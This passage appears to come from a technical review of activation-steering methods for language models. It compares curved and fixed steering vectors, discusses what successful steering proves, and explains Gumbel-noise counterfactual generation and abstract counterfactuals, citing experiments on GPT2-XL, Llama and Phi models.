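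They compared this curved method with a fixed mean-difference vector on eight traits in two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. The curved method had the larger effect in ten of the sixteen comparisons, the fixed vector in five, and one was a tie. These results are more mixed than their claim that the curved method "consistently outperforms" the fixed one. In Llama, the curved method raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for the fixed vector. For rudeness, rated out of 100, the fixed vector added 86 points and the curved method added 26.

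The largest gap was in how readily Phi accepted correction from people, where the curved method added 93 percentage points and the fixed vector added 2. Part of this gap may come from the strengths tested, because the same strength value corresponds to different distances in the two sets of coordinates. The comparison measures only the size of the intended change, so a method could score well while making the text worse.

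Raval and colleagues also examined why one direction might not be enough. They grouped Llama's hidden states for one trait by position and computed a separate mean difference for each group. The group vectors pointed well away from the overall mean difference. Some of this spread would appear even if the true offset were constant, because incidental variation in the starting points also affects the differences. On some traits, the curved method took longer steps for texts with longer offsets (a rank correlation of 0.54 for self-awareness), but on others step length and offset length were almost unrelated.

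### What a successful push proves

Successful steering shows that the added vector influences the output, but not that real counterfactual pairs differ by that vector. For a small push v, the change in the log-odds between two answers is approximately g·v, where g measures how sensitive those log-odds are to each coordinate of the hidden state. Suppose g is (1, 0) and the true offset between counterfactual pairs is (2, 5). Adding (2, 0) or (2, −5) would change the log-odds by about 2, the same as adding the true offset.

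A longer text adds more conditions, but a judge who only checks whether the text sounds happy ignores most of them. In practice, the conditions constrain the vector only loosely. Braun and colleagues built vectors for the same behaviour from the same questions, using different prompt formats, and found cosine similarities as low as 0.07 between them. Vectors that different can't all be close to one true offset, yet no format clearly steered better than the rest.

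Vectors computed from images can also steer writing, as Zeng and colleagues showed using pairs of images and models that generate both images and text. In one of these models, the image vectors had on average 74 percent of the effect of the text vectors. Even a vector for low image resolution, a property text doesn't have, made a model write less and express more uncertainty. Transfer worked best when a concept's image and text vectors pointed in similar directions, so the success isn't accidental, but the two vectors are still different.

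Some directions strongly affect a model's behaviour without representing the intended concept. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) looks for "sharp" directions, along which the effect of a steering vector changes most abruptly. In all 36 conditions tested, pushing along them reversed the intended behaviour on 53 to 100 percent of inputs. The paper describes these directions as noise, because pushing either way along them disrupted the model's behaviour.

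A failed steering attempt doesn't refute the hypothesis either, since the vector may be a poor estimate of the offset or may be applied to the wrong tokens. A direct test would compare the steered hidden state with the one the model computes for the rewritten prompt.

### Replaying a sentence with the same luck

Language models choose words partly at random, so a steered text can differ from the original for reasons other than the edit. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) holds this randomness fixed, so that comparing the two texts word by word shows what else the edit changes.

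A model normally samples each token from its softmax probabilities. An equivalent way is to add independent random noise to each token's score before the softmax and pick the highest total, as long as the noise follows a bell-like but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution. The method then has three steps:

1. For each token of the original sentence, draw totals that could have produced it. The observed token gets a total first, and every other token then gets a lower one.
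2. Subtract the original scores from the totals, which leaves the noise.
3. Generate a sentence with the edited model, adding the same noise to its scores at each position. Use fresh noise if the new sentence is longer.

In this invented example, the original sentence continued with "nurse", and an edit has changed the gender:

| Next word | Original score | Drawn total | Noise | Score after the edit | New total |
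|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| doctor | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| pilot | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The edited model still writes "nurse". With fresh noise, it would have written something else 52 percent of the time, and we might have attributed the change to the edit. If the edit had instead changed the scores for "nurse" and "doctor" to 1.0 and 2.0, the totals would have been 2.0 and 2.8, and the model would have written "doctor".

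Ravfogel and colleagues applied this to 500 sentences that GPT2-XL or Llama-3-8B had continued from the first five words of a Wikipedia sentence. Most of these sentences had nothing to do with the edits, so a precise edit should have left them unchanged. The most precise method was MEMIT, which changes a model's weights to alter one fact, such as placing the Louvre in Rome. It still changed the sentences by 10 to 15 percent in edit distance. A fixed vector for honesty and MiMiC's affine map for gender both changed them more.

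Related sentences showed other unintended changes. Of 75 sentences about the Louvre in Paris, 54.6 percent placed it in Rome after the edit, and the rest still placed it in Paris. In one sentence, the museum's stated founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and the stated founding date changed from 1308 to 1108. The edit apparently also introduced other things the model associates with Rome, much as the gender edits to biographies also changed occupations.

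Edit distance may overstate such side effects. Each new word becomes part of the context for the next, so one early change can alter everything after it. The noise is also fixed to each position in the text, so if the edited model inserts a word, the noise that helped produce "nurse" applies one place too early in the sentence. The Gumbel distribution is an assumption, since other ways of sampling give the same probabilities but different counterfactual texts. Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice on the grounds that it is simple and has long been used in models of human decisions.

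The recovered noise does help preserve wording. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) used it to generate improved versions of students' writing. They changed the prompt rather than the hidden states, and multiplied the noise by an adjustable factor to control how closely the new text followed the old. On one set of essays, the generated texts were more similar to the originals and closer to the requested grades than those from three other methods.

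### Same noise, different meaning

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that reusing the noise behind each token may not preserve what the text means. In their example, a model playing an adventure game meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. If the bear becomes a lion and option 2 now means confronting it, reusing the noise still makes the token "2" more likely, so a cautious player becomes more likely to act recklessly. They also show a biography that no longer matches the original profession after the model is steered on gender and the text is regenerated with the same noise.

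To fix this, they recover noise for a summary of the meaning, such as "cautious" or "nurse", instead of for each token. The method first infers the noise behind the original summary and uses it to predict the summary after the edit. It then samples texts from the edited model, giving more weight to those that fit the predicted summary. A person can define the possible summaries, or another language model can suggest them. In tests on a text game, biographies and Reddit comments, this kept the meaning more consistent than replaying the token noise did.

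But the method carries over only what is in the summary. If the summary includes the profession but not the college, the new biography may name a different college, and we couldn't tell whether steering or resampling had changed it. Token noise is better for finding side effects that nobody thought to list, although it will also flag harmless changes of wording.
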